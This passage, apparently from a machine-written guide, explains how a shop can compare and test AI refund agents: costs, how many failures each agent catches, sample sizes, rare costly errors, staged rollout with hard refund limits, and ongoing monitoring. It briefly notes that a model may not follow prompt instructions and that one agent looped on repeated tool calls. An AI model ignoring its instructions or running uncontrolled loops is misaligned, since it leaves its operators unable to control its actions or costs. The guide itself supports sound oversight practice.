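| Cost of uncaught failures | $1,800 | $600 |
| **Monthly total** | **$3,056** | **$1,330** |

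The agent with the lower score costs less than half as much in total, and its lower price per trial is only part of the reason. If the accurate agent also cost $0.19 per trial, its total would be $2,146, still $816 more than the cautious agent's. At equal prices, the accurate agent would be the better choice only if an uncaught failure cost less than $19.20. A failure might cost that little if the agent were drafting replies for staff to edit, but probably not when it sends out money.

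Staff could also handle everything themselves for $4,000, assuming they make no mistakes. The accurate agent would cost more than that if each uncaught failure cost more than about $91.

Princeton's *Key Findings* calls 90% success unacceptable for full automation if the failures are unpredictable. The cautious agent also succeeds 90% of the time, but it recognises most of its failures, so staff can correct them. If it recognised only 40% of them, as the accurate agent does, the failures it missed would alone cost $3,600.

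The share of failures caught is also the hardest input to measure, because only failed trials provide information about it. In a test of 300 requests, the accurate agent would fail about 15 and catch six of those failures, so the 95% interval for its catch rate would be about 20% to 64%. The cautious agent would catch 27 of 30, for an interval of 74% to 97%. Even if the accurate agent's true rate were 64% and the cautious agent's were 74%, the cautious agent would cost less, at about $2,200 compared with $2,380. If the results were closer, the shop would need more trials before choosing.

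An average cost of $60 per uncaught failure can also hide a rare, expensive one. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are benign but a few are catastrophic. If 29 of the accurate agent's 30 uncaught failures cost $10 each and one costs $1,510, the average is still $60. A failure that happens once in 1,000 requests has about an 18% chance of appearing in a test of 200. To be 95% confident that its rate is below one in 1,000, the shop would need about 3,000 trials with no such failure. Limiting the amount the agent can refund is a cheaper way to protect against large losses.

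The share of the work completed is also a poor guide to how much harm the missing part could cause. In *Fable 5 vs. GLM-5.2 on real-world agentic tasks*, a comparison by the software company Composio, GLM-5.2 gave 92% of the right answer in a security audit. The missing 8% was ten leaked credentials, any of which an attacker might have used.

### Testing the agent in the shop

To get its own figures for this calculation, the shop can take 300 of its recent requests at random, remove the personal data, and have experienced staff list every acceptable outcome for each. The agent should have the same tools, permissions and policy in the test as in use. Rare, expensive cases, such as a customer claiming the same refund twice, belong in a separate set, because adding many of them to the main set would distort the success rate. Before the test, the shop should also decide what results it will accept,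 including a maximum rate of wrong amounts and a minimum share of failures caught.

The next step is a read-only trial on live requests. The agent can look up real orders, but `refund_item` only records what it would have done. Staff handle the same requests without seeing the agent's proposals, and a second person examines every disagreement. Staff can be wrong too, as METR's maintainers showed when they rejected a third of the human patches. The trial also can't test the whole conversation. In the lamp case, the agent would need to ask which lamp broke, but the customer is talking to a staff member. The shop can give the agent the finished conversation and compare its decision with the right one, but it can't test whether the agent asks good questions until customers talk to it.

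If the results are good enough, the agent can start handling a random share of real requests, while staff handle the rest for comparison. That share must include enough requests to reveal problems. If 3% of requests end in uncaught failures, a release covering 50 requests has a 22% chance of containing none, and one covering 200 has less than a 1% chance. During this stage, the refund tool itself should reject amounts above a limit, such as $50. An instruction in the prompt is weaker protection because the model may not follow it. The shop also needs a rule for when to stop the release and a way to reverse wrong refunds.

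The shop has to monitor even the requests that seemed to go well, because some of them may be failures that nobody caught. Customers won't report all of these, since someone who receives too much money has little reason to complain. Staff should check a random sample of completed requests every month. For the cautious agent, 865 requests a month go through without review, and ten of those are failures. A sample of 100 would contain about one failure on average, and none about 29% of the time, so the shop needs to combine several months of samples to estimate the failure rate. It should also track the number of tool calls, the time and the cost per request, and stop a trial that keeps repeating the same call, as GLM did at Funnel.

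The shop should rerun its own tasks after any change to the model, harness, tools or refund policy, and at regular intervals in case a provider has changed something without notice. It can turn failures from real use into new test tasks, but it should report those results separately from results on the original 300. Otherwise the test gets harder with each addition, and an agent that hasn't changed will appear to be getting worse.
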